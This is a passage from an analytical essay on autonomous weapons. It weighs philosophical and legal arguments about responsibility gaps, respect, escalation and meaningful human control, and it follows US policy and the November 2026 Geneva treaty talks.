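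Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths should prefer that robot to those soldiers, other things being equal. But someone who thinks every surrendering person is owed a reasonable effort could reject it, because the soldiers' poor record doesn't lessen that obligation. Sparrow leaves the choice open, but Arkin's evidence of soldiers' bad behavior supports only the lowest standard.

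### Compassion and unlawful orders

Critics also say that robots can't feel compassion. Heller answers that the law doesn't require a soldier to spare a lawful target, and that compassion can't prevent a mistake. Compassion also makes little difference to a crew dropping bombs from 25,000 feet.

He adds that mercy can put soldiers at risk. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view, and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

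Such mercy may be more common than Heller suggests. He cites figures from Vietnam showing that about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy, but Arkin cites interviews from the Second World War in which only 15% said they had fired during an engagement. Historians have questioned the 15% figure, and soldiers may hold their fire for reasons other than mercy. Arkin treats this reluctance as a difficulty in training soldiers, though it presumably also spared lives.

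Compassion may matter more when a soldier receives an order to kill civilians. He can refuse, though Heller points out that many soldiers have obeyed. Heller suggests that engineers could program a robot never to attack anyone it classifies as a civilian, and prevent commanders from overriding this. That would be a valuable safeguard in an army that wants to obey the law, but a government planning a massacre could leave it out or have the robot classify the victims as fighters.

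### A person aided by a machine

An army can use a remotely controlled robot instead of a frightened soldier or a robot acting alone. This already provides much of what Arkin wants, because the person making the decision is in no physical danger and has less reason to shoot first. Software could help that person by enlarging the image, highlighting a raised hand or warning that a supposed rifle looks more like a sickle. If machines are better at recognising objects and people are better at understanding a mother's fear, a well-designed combination could do better than either.

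Such a combination can still fail. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model, and the operators disregarded signs that they were watching the wrong one. Although the operators were far from danger, an Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

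Heller also argues that people who supervise a fast machine must decide under pressure, and may trust it too much or too little. He would rather have people choose the targets and certify the weapon before the battle, when they can think calmly. People reason better when calm, but they can still lack facts. The planners of the strike on the school in Minab were not under fire, yet they relied on an outdated record. People who certify a robot in advance also can't see the particular mother and children it will meet.

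A useful trial would therefore compare soldiers alone, robots alone and people aided by software. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. The result would probably depend on the task, because a person has time to help when a robot is watching a house but not when a missile is seconds from a ship.

If jamming cuts the radio link, the person can't help. The army may then have to choose between an autonomous robot and a cruder weapon such as artillery, and Wood's comparison with the bomb becomes relevant again. But sometimes the army can wait, and a fair comparison would have to include the civilians who would survive if it waited.

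## Objections that would remain if robots were competent

If a robot shot fewer of the wrong people than good soldiers did in a fair trial in a realistic town, the competence argument would no longer apply to that robot. Critics could still say that nobody would be held accountable for the people it killed wrongly, that a machine denies the worth of anyone it kills, however well it chooses its targets, or that accurate robots would lead to more wars.

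### Sparrow's search for someone to blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly surrendering. The robot has not malfunctioned. It understands the situation and has a reason for attacking, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom a court could try for the robot's attack.

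Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that kills people without anyone being responsible treats them "like vermin", and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Armies that never face prosecution also have less reason to avoid crimes. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

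It may be unfair to blame the programmers when a robot attacks the wrong targets, though they are an obvious choice. If they warned the army that this might happen, the army took on the risk by using the robot. A robot that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

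Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair for existing weapons but becomes less fair as robots choose more for themselves, because the commander's orders then influence what the robot does without determining it.

The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow counts this as punishment only if the machine suffers, and in a way that would seriously wrong it if it were innocent. A machine like that would have the moral standing of a person. Sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier, so the army would lose its reason for building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes seriously the idea that robots themselves could be responsible, but even some defenders of these weapons don't. Ognjen Arandjelović, in *A Case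 for 'Killer Robots'*, finds it hard to believe that anyone sincerely thinks they could suffer.

Sparrow compared robots that choose their own targets to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He concluded that using the robots is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that faster combat and vulnerable radio links would push armies to drop the requirement.

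When a robot wrongfully kills someone and nobody can fairly be blamed, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Competence would make such deaths rarer, but the problem would remain. If a robot kills one surrendering soldier a year where human troops would have killed ten, someone still needs to answer for that death.

### Negligence and accepted failure rates

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give someone a dangerous task they aren't competent to do, just as it is to let a learner drive alone. By the same reasoning, the generals and politicians who send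 out a half-competent robot are to blame for what it does.

This argument is convincing for a robot that isn't ready, but less so for one that has passed every reasonable test. A robot can't become responsible for its own actions the way a learner driver does after passing the driving test, and a commander who relied on good tests wasn't negligent.

Simpson and Müller argue that some deaths are nobody's fault. If a bridge collapses, the engineer is to blame for putting too much sand in the concrete, or the driver for taking a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit. But nobody is to blame if the cause is a flood that comes once in 300 years, because building every bridge to withstand one would waste money that could do more good elsewhere. Regulators could likewise set a level of reliability that engineers would have to meet and conditions of use that commanders would have to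 respect. If the level allowed robots to attack one civilian for every 100 fighters, those civilians' deaths would be tragic, but nobody would be to blame. The robot's maker might still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect.

People who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept its risks, while civilians in an enemy country have agreed to nothing. Simpson and Müller answer this objection by comparing ways to protect 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying:

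| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at a minority's expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

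Protecting most people by putting a minority at greater risk saves more lives than halving everyone's risk. But it benefits the others by making a million people five times as likely to die, and those people could reasonably refuse. Removing the risk for half the population is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think good robots would likewise reduce risk unequally without making anyone worse off, because the attacker's soldiers would be out of danger and the enemy's civilians would be in less danger than before. They therefore require that robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

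A robot could appear to pass this test but fail it. If the robot tended to mistake long tools for rifles, the average risk might fall while the risk rose for one group, such as men who carry those tools to work. Those men would be like the unlucky million. The test also assumes that the war would happen anyway. If a government attacks only because robots make attacking easier, the robots have left civilians worse off than they would have been in peace.

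In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow adds that the army offering to reduce the danger to civilians is also creating it. The army is in effect telling them that it will endanger them with either robots or soldiers, and choosing robots under those conditions is hardly free consent. He is right about an aggressor, but his point is weaker against a country fighting off an invasion in its own towns, because the invader created the danger there.

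### What a court could do

Heller analyzes responsibility under criminal law. A person who uses a robot is guilty of a war crime if they intend to commit one or know that one is virtually certain to result. Under some international law, knowingly taking the risk is enough. He imagines a robot that mistakes police uniforms for army uniforms and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may have been unaware of this weakness, while the programmer who tested the software knew about it. A court could then convict the programmer of aiding the crime.

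Heller agrees that if nobody foresaw a robot's mistake, nobody is criminally responsible for it. But he points out that a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, or a child's stuffed animal for a grenade, has not committed a war crime either, even if he was grossly negligent. Heller therefore thinks the important question is whether robots would make such mistakes more often than soldiers.

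Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing to prevent or punish them. A robot can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't make a commander responsible for it as he would be for a soldier. But he can be responsible for crimes committed by the people under his control who program or operate the robot. In the case of Naser Orić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that prosecutors needn't identify the individual culprits if they can show that the culprits belonged to a group the commander controlled.

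This ruling reduces what critics call the problem of "many hands", in which so many people worked on a weapon that each can blame another. The problem can arise even without an autonomous weapon. After the strike on the school in Minab, for example, the analysts, the planners and the maker of the Maven software could each blame someone else.

Heller's comparison with soldiers overlooks that a soldier who kills a child by mistake can still explain what he saw, apologise to the parents or lose his post, even if a court acquits him. Sparrow wanted relatives to have an answer, not just the chance of a conviction. A robot's records may show only that a score passed a threshold. The officer who launched the robot can apologise for launching it, but he never decided to shoot this child. Other philosophers have suggested that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever a robot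 does. This would be fairer than choosing someone to blame afterwards, because the officer could refuse, and it would give the parents a person to face.

By 2016 Sparrow had come to suspect that his argument depends on a demanding idea of autonomy. He thought that some weapons in development would have no agency and would only carry out their commanders' intentions. At its strongest, then, the responsibility objection supports a total ban on robots whose choices nobody can foresee or control, whether they target people or tanks. For simpler robots it supports conditions on their use, such as a named officer for each mission, reliable records and compensation for victims.

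### Whether being killed by a machine denies a person's worth

The objection from respect applies even when the robot kills a lawful target. One of its best-known statements is the philosopher Peter Asaro's 2012 article, *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. Asaro wrote that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life" (quoted in Kahn 2022). According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' summary of the article, people and states have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force by itself.

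Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, made a similar argument in 2013. The summary of his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* says that robots perhaps "should not have the power of life and death over human beings". He told the Human Rights Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. In a later essay that Heller quotes, Heyns argued that a human being should "decide afresh" each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to data points, and that a machine can't understand the value of a life because it isn't alive.

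Heller argues against the objection that robots don't understand the value of a life by comparing them with other weapons, such as shells, that don't understand it either. Gunners who fire a barrage don't know who is in the area they hit. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it. Heller says that in all these cases, as with a robot, people made the decision to kill when they chose what kind of target to attack. He also doubts that victims would care whether a person or a program fired. Someone under bombardment can't tell the difference, and a quick death from an accurate machine may be less terrible than bleeding to death from a badly aimed bullet.

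Unlike a shell, which kills whoever is in a place that somebody chose to hit, a robot kills a man because a program examined him and put him in a category, and no person ever considered him. Some people will find this worse. But the same kind of examination lets the robot spare the man's neighbour, which a shell can't do. Landmines are a less helpful comparison for defenders of robots, because many states have banned anti-personnel mines. Sparrow notes that the comparison may simply make people more uncomfortable with mines.

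#### Sparrow's argument from convention

Sparrow bases his version of the objection on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons and not merely as obstacles. A robot seems to make this impossible, because nobody decides that a particular enemy should die. But Sparrow concedes that one could treat the robot as a tool. The officer who launches it would then have the required relationship with the people it kills, even without knowing who they are, as an officer who launches a cruise missile might.

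Sparrow bases his objection on what using a robot to kill expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention and can change over time. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill people also shows contempt by today's conventions, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to doing so. He admits that this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty against such weapons.

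The argument explains how something can be disrespectful even if it causes no extra suffering. Its weakness is that people may be hostile to killer robots mainly because they expect the robots to shoot the wrong people. If robots proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, that hostility might fade, and Sparrow's argument would weaken as it did. It would also help to know what people in war zones think, since they have the most to gain or lose.

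### Killing for the right reasons

Another version of the objection concerns the killer's reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that killing even the right target can be wrong if the killer doesn't act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, and they think a computer program has neither. Arandjelović reports that one way to support the claim that reasons matter is to imagine a soldier with no conscience who follows every order but happens never to receive an immoral one. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war even though he does nothing forbidden.

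The unease may instead arise because such a soldier would do terrible things if his orders changed, whereas the imagined robot always chooses correctly. Arandjelović also doubts that many soldiers kill for the right reasons, since most let their governments judge whether a war is just. He adds that a program's stored knowledge can count as a reason if it leads the program to act. This seems to stretch the word "reason", and defenders of the robots don't need it. They can say that the reasons are the commander's, as when he orders artillery to fire at people the gunners never see.

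Purves and his colleagues accepted, in a passage that Heller quotes, that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh their objection. On their view, an army should prefer soldiers when robots are only slightly better, and perhaps use robots when they are much better. Other critics would refuse robots however many lives they saved. Heller thinks no argument can refute these critics, but that they would have to explain to the families of the 9,000 people robots would have saved why preventing death by machine was more important than preventing those deaths.

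Some people also think that killing ought to weigh on somebody's conscience. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) treats this burden as a reason to develop the robots, arguing that young soldiers now carry much of the guilt and psychological harm of their country's wars and that reliable robots would spare them. That would benefit the soldiers, but whether it would be good for everyone else depends on whether soldiers' distress makes governments and voters more reluctant to fight.

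These objections from respect support a ban on robots targeting people, but not on robots destroying incoming missiles, which disrespects nobody. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini reach a similar position in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, which would allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons that attack objects and curb it for lethal ones. Tanks are a harder case because they have people inside. It isn't obvious why a robot that attacks a man by recognising his tank shows him more respect than one that targets him on foot.

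### Whether safer wars would mean more wars

A robot that spares both soldiers and civilians could make war easier to start. Heyns warned of this in 2013, according to The Hill's *UN official calls for ban on 'killer robots'*. *No Evil Robots*, an old web page by a robotics researcher, similarly argues that the people who send the robots risk less and may feel less responsible, so they may use force more often.

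Heller, who rejects most objections to autonomous weapons, finds the objection that they would make it easier to go to war the most persuasive. Voters in democracies dislike losing soldiers, and research has found that such losses reduce their support for wars. Voters also dislike killing foreign civilians. In experiments in two Western countries, support for military action fell as the civilian death toll rose, even when the victims belonged to another religion. Robots that replaced soldiers would weaken the first reason to stay out of a war, and robots that also killed fewer civilians would weaken the second, so this objection becomes stronger as robots become more competent.

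Robots that reduced deaths per war could still increase total deaths if they made wars more frequent. If they cut deaths in the average war by a fifth, a rise of a quarter in the number of equally large wars would cancel the benefit. If they halved deaths, the number of wars would have to double. Nobody can estimate the reduction in deaths or the rise in wars with much confidence.

However, governments can already attack from a safe distance. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab put no American pilot at risk. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), Müller concludes that autonomous weapons add little to the risk of war that remotely controlled ones create. He also expects that risk to fall again once the other side has the same weapons. That is less certain, because both governments would then lose few soldiers by going to war, and many countries might never catch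 up.

Heller worries about the morality of using soldiers' deaths as a deterrent. If the deterrent fails, the soldiers die and the leaders who started the war usually don't. A ban would also bind a country like Ukraine that is fighting for its survival.

Arandjelović goes further and predicts fewer wars. He reasons that two powers with robot armies would gain little by having the machines destroy each other, and that a country without robots would be mad to resist one that had them, because giving in would save its soldiers' lives, though it might lose its independence. This prediction is hard to believe, because weaker countries often fight, and a government that expected no resistance would have more reason to invade. Arandjelović replies that states care about their reputations. That concern may restrain some of them, but it didn't prevent the invasion of Ukraine.

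This objection also applies to many kinds of long-range weapons, including remotely piloted drones. Followed consistently, it would support a total ban on those weapons too, which no major power is likely to accept. It better supports limits on use, such as requiring a legislature to approve an attack even when no soldiers will be at risk.

### Cheap copies

One person can fly only a few drones at once, so a large attack by remote control needs many pilots, any of whom might refuse or inform the police. If drones choose their own victims, one person can launch thousands. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has suggested that a single person could kill many thousands of people by releasing tiny armed robots, according to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*. Better targeting can make this danger worse, because a robot that is very good at recognising members of an ethnic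 group would be useful to someone planning to massacre them.

If the 2025 estimate for automated guidance in Ukraine is right, 100 drones could hit 50 to 100 targets instead of about 12. A pilot still has to mark each target, so this isn't evidence that anyone can yet do what Russell described. But the pilots' time is one of the main remaining limits, and a drone that chose its own targets would remove it.

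Müller agrees that the consequences "would certainly be bad" if killer robots became cheap and easy to obtain, and he wants to prevent their spread. That may be difficult. Arandjelović observes that much of the necessary research is public, because the same methods have everyday uses, and that states steal many of each other's remaining secrets. He takes this as a sign that the great powers will balance each other, but published methods are also available to terrorists.

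A ban could stop factories from producing millions of small drones that hunt people, so fewer would be lost or stolen, though it wouldn't stop a terrorist from writing software. The danger of terrorists getting these weapons therefore supports export controls and a ban on targeting people, at least with small weapons that are easy to mass-produce. It doesn't support banning a ship's gun, which is too large to carry away.

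### Machines reacting to machines

Two robots that each work well could still start a fight that neither government wanted. Suppose a patrol drone turns sharply near a border, and the other side's defences treat the turn as an attack and fire. The drone's companions fire back at the launcher, and nearby batteries join in before an officer has looked at a screen. Each machine followed a rule that seemed sensible when tested alone. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer list escalation and failures "cascading at machine speed" among the concerns about these weapons.

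Robots could also calm a crisis, because an army can risk letting them wait before firing. Müller quotes Joseph Dyer's remark that armed robots "can fire second". Armies might allow this on a quiet border, but they would be less willing in a fast air battle, where a machine that waits is likely to be destroyed and may leave a ship undefended. Sparrow expected such competition to remove people from the process, because once one country's weapons could fight without human approval, every other country would want the same.

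The evidence from 2026 is indirect. The software-assisted strikes on Iran show how fast an attack can now proceed, but they don't show one machine's actions triggering another's. The danger is plausible, but it has not been well measured.

A ban on targeting people would do little to prevent autonomous weapons from starting an exchange of fire between rival forces, because the first shots would probably hit drones, radars or ships. Limits on use would help more. Armies could keep autonomous weapons away from rival forces in peacetime and require a person's approval before any weapon returned fire at another country's territory.

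### Müller's defence

Müller compares robots with human soldiers in real wars, in which soldiers rape, take revenge and shoot people out of fear. A robot does none of these things unless someone programs it to. Investigators often can't establish who did what in a war, but a robot can keep a full record of its orders and actions, which would make crimes easier to prove and therefore less common. He says police officers similarly commit fewer crimes when they have to film themselves. On this view, robots would narrow the existing responsibility gap.

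He wants binding technical standards for distinction and proportionality, rather than self-regulation by armies, and would make it a war crime to build or distribute a robot that fell short of them. Users would be responsible for sending a robot into conditions it wasn't designed for. If everyone took proper care and the robot still killed the wrong person, the death would be an accident, like a death from a properly tested drug.

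The argument is strongest when combined with the test he developed with Simpson. Suppose a war will happen anyway, and robots would endanger every group of civilians less than soldiers or remotely controlled weapons would. Those civilians have good reason to want the robots, and so do the soldiers who would otherwise fight. A government that refuses to use them must accept extra deaths to protect a principle that most of those who die will never have agreed to. It is hard to see how anyone could justify the refusal to them.

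But the argument depends on all of those conditions. Müller accepts that robots would raise the probability of war in the short run, and says how bad this is depends mainly on which states acquire them first. He expected these to be the United States, China and Russia. He also calls the overall balance very hard to judge, which is why his title says "probably".

The benefit he hopes for from better records depends on what armies do with them. The Pentagon has not yet published its findings on the Minab strike, and even a perfect recording cannot help a family learn what happened if it stays classified. The benefit would be much more likely if an independent body had the right to see the data.

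Müller concludes that states should regulate killer robots rather than ban them, but his conclusion covers very different machines. His reasons fit an expensive naval drone that attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea, because a military can test such a drone and keep track of every copy. They apply much less well to a cheap drone that hunts people. His own fear of such weapons spreading is a reason to ban the cheap drones, even if he is right about the naval ones.

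## What human control requires and how states have tried to secure it

Most people who want to regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban all of them rely on "meaningful human control", the standard that people must keep real control over each use of force. Almost anyone can accept this standard, partly because it does not define real control. Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics who used to fly fighters for the US Navy, complained in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the phrase is "ill-defined". It could mean that a person approves the target beforehand, launches the weapon (perhaps from 4,000 miles away), or watches it until impact and can abort.

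The phrase "human control" settles very little by itself. It is more useful if one asks what the person knows about the target and its surroundings, whether they have time to think, and whether they can still stop the attack.

### Approving, limiting and aborting

Suppose software gives an officer a list of 40 targets and she has ten minutes to approve it, or 15 seconds for each target. No attack can go ahead without her approval, but she has hardly any basis for refusing it, because in 15 seconds she can only read a location and a score, and perhaps glance at a picture. She can't find out how old the picture is, or whether an analyst has recorded in another database that the building is now a school, as happened with Minab.

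Giving a human operator more time to think would improve control more than moving the operator closer to the shot. Cummings describes how American forces plan strikes on fixed targets, with analysts and weapons specialists comparing options for days or weeks before a senior official consults lawyers and approves the target. The pilot who drops the bomb has much less chance to think, because he is also watching for missiles and trying to reach the right position. Cummings concludes that the most meaningful control over such a strike probably comes when the official approves the target.

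Slow approval can fail too. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had given the air force the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers missed the mistake.

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon can't approve each target, but he can limit what it attacks, where and for how long. The smaller the area and the shorter the time, the fewer harmless things the weapon will come across. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour enters each square kilometre, and the software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. A drone that searches four square kilometres for half an hour will come across about two civilian vehicles, so there is roughly a 2% chance that it mistakes one for a tank. A drone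 with the same software that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours will come across about 600 and mistake about six for tanks. The commander can also limit the number of warheads, since a drone that carries only one can hit only one wrong target.

The commander seems to control the short mission, even if jamming prevents him from recalling the drone, because most of what he knew at launch will still be true when it attacks. By the fifth hour of the long mission, he can only guess whether that information is still true. If the drone targeted people, he would have to guess on both missions.

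A person who can only abort an attack has the weakest control of the three. Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. A drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres in that time. The delay matters most against incoming rockets, which is why armed forces let some defensive systems fire by themselves. In other attacks, noticing that something is wrong is harder than reacting in time. Some weapons send back video until impact, so an operator might realise at the last moment that the coordinates were wrong, but Cummings expects hurry and stress to make this unreliable. Someone supervising 20 drones may be looking at the wrong screen, and the abort button won't work if the enemy jams the radio.

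### What can go wrong with a person in the loop

Winfield's first objection on I'm a Scientist was to remote-controlled armed robots. He told the pupil that it is very hard to understand a battle when "you're not there and just looking through a robot's cameras". He expected operators to make more mistakes as a result, and to shoot civilians or soldiers on their own side. This is plausible, because a soldier standing in a street can hear shouting behind him or notice that the shops are open, while a robot's operator sees only what is in front of the lens. More cameras and microphones would help only if the operator had time to use them.

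But being there doesn't prevent such mistakes. On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the colleague on the same plane who was talking to the F-15 pilots didn't know. According to Cummings, one government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

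The F-15 pilots were on the scene and still lacked a fact that somebody on their own side had. Winfield's worry about cameras is therefore one example of a wider problem, that the person deciding may lack important information. A remote operator is out of danger and so can often wait for that information. Neither Winfield nor Cummings gives figures on whether remote operators make more mistakes than soldiers on the spot.

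A person in the loop may also defer to the machine's advice, as the Patriot crew may have done when it shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Two officers in the loop with the same formal powers could get very different results from the imaginary system described earlier, which flagged about 20 civilians and 10 fighters in a town. An officer who catches nine out of ten of its mistakes leaves about two civilians on the list, while one who approves nine out of ten suggestions, whatever they show, leaves about 18.

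Deferring to a targeting system is often reasonable at first. At the front line, where nearly everyone the system flags is a fighter, an officer who checks 200 suggestions may find no mistakes and begin to check less. If her unit then moves to a town, the habit becomes dangerous, even though her screen looks the same. An army could test for this by adding known mistakes to the lists used in training and counting how many its officers reject. It could also have officers record their own judgement before they see the system's suggestion.

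### Certifying the weapon

Because people decide badly in a hurry, Cummings would have humans exercise most of their control before the battle. She proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. At the strategic level, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. At the design level, a weapon's manufacturers and the forces that buy it must prove that it identifies targets better than people would in similar circumstances. It must also respond better than people to unexpected events, follow the rules of engagement and resist hacking. Cummings would end the American policy that protects manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon if it ever met her standard.

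In 2019 she judged that the Tomahawk cruise missile met the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but that no weapon using machine learning to find moving targets did. Vision software has improved greatly since then. Her more basic objection was that engineers don't know how to predict when a network will misidentify something, and that is still true when the network has to identify people or work in unfamiliar surroundings.

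The strike on the school in Minab is a problem for the other half of Cummings's proposal. The Tomahawks apparently went where people had sent them, so a certificate for the missile would have been correct but would not have prevented the strike. Cummings acknowledged that people make mistakes in approving targets. She thought that at this level "the line of accountability is quite clear", but the public still doesn't know who was to blame for Minab.

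Certification and human control depend on each other, although Cummings presents certification as an alternative. A commander can't sensibly choose an area and a time limit for a weapon unless tests have shown how often it is wrong. But a test done two years earlier can't establish that a valley is empty on the evening the weapon is used.

Her argument against a ban is weaker. She says a ban would rule out weapons that armies already use reliably, but her example is again the Tomahawk, which the main treaty proposals would not cover because people choose its target.

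### The treaty that the Red Cross and campaigners want

The ICRC wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". For the others, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. These are largely the limits that gave the commander in the valley his control.

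According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), a weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its operator can't predict the outcome of using force, because of either its design or what happens during use. This turns the competence argument into a legal rule, but the rule needs a threshold because nobody can predict any weapon perfectly. A treaty would do better to require known error rates in the conditions of use than to focus on "non-deterministic" AI, which can give different answers to the same input and especially worries the ICRC. A die is non-deterministic, yet anyone can work out how many sixes to expect in 6,000 throws. Deterministic systems can also be hard to predict, since a network that always gives the same answer to the same picture may still respond unexpectedly to a new one.

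The prohibition on targeting people is easier to apply because investigators can examine what a weapon's sensors and software react to. Targeting people is also the task for which the evidence of these weapons' competence is weakest. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would extend the prohibition to weapons that target people "by design or in practice" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). That wording would prevent a company from avoiding the rule by selling an anti-vehicle drone that also attacks pedestrians.

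The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants much the same treaty. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, it welcomed the ICRC's proposed prohibitions and the rules to keep other systems under human control. Such a treaty would not satisfy Winfield, because remote-controlled guns would remain legal.

The ICRC cites as a precedent the protocol that prohibited blinding laser weapons before they were widely used. It shows that states can act early, but few of them needed the weapon they gave up. Autonomous weapons could let an army keep fighting when the enemy jams its radios, and a country in Ukraine's position would find that ability much harder to give up.

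### American policy

The United States sets its rules in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and Sari still treated the January 2023 version as current in 2026. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons realistically, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

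The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The word "appropriate" lets the amount of judgement vary with the weapon and the situation, which makes sense for a ship's gun, but it also lets the Pentagon decide that a commander who launches a drone for six hours has exercised enough judgement. The reviews resemble what Cummings wants and are probably the most valuable part of the directive. But the department checks itself and can rewrite the directive whenever it chooses.

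*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which had fought Anthropic over a contractual limit on such weapons, is preparing to use more of them. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for making the plans more definite (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

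The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. It largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have held their main talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group agreed on those elements in September 2026, although American and Russian opposition was already raising doubts about the result (Le Poidevin, 2026).

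The convention's review conference, planned for 16 to 20 November in Geneva, was the chance to turn the elements into a treaty. In August, the UN and the ICRC said it "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny reports that the Irish-led plan provided for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and that Britain did not support it.

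Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the text grew weaker as the week went on. Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, followed the changes:

| Stage | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
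| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The Russian delegation reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference therefore ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

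#### The reasons each side gave

Russia contended that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that it also raised procedural objections and cited its earlier paper arguing for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States again favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that both countries, as leading developers of AI weapons, also want fewer restrictions.

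Most participating governments replied that existing laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The ICRC takes a middle position, accepting that existing law already restricts these weapons but denying that it settles every question they raise.

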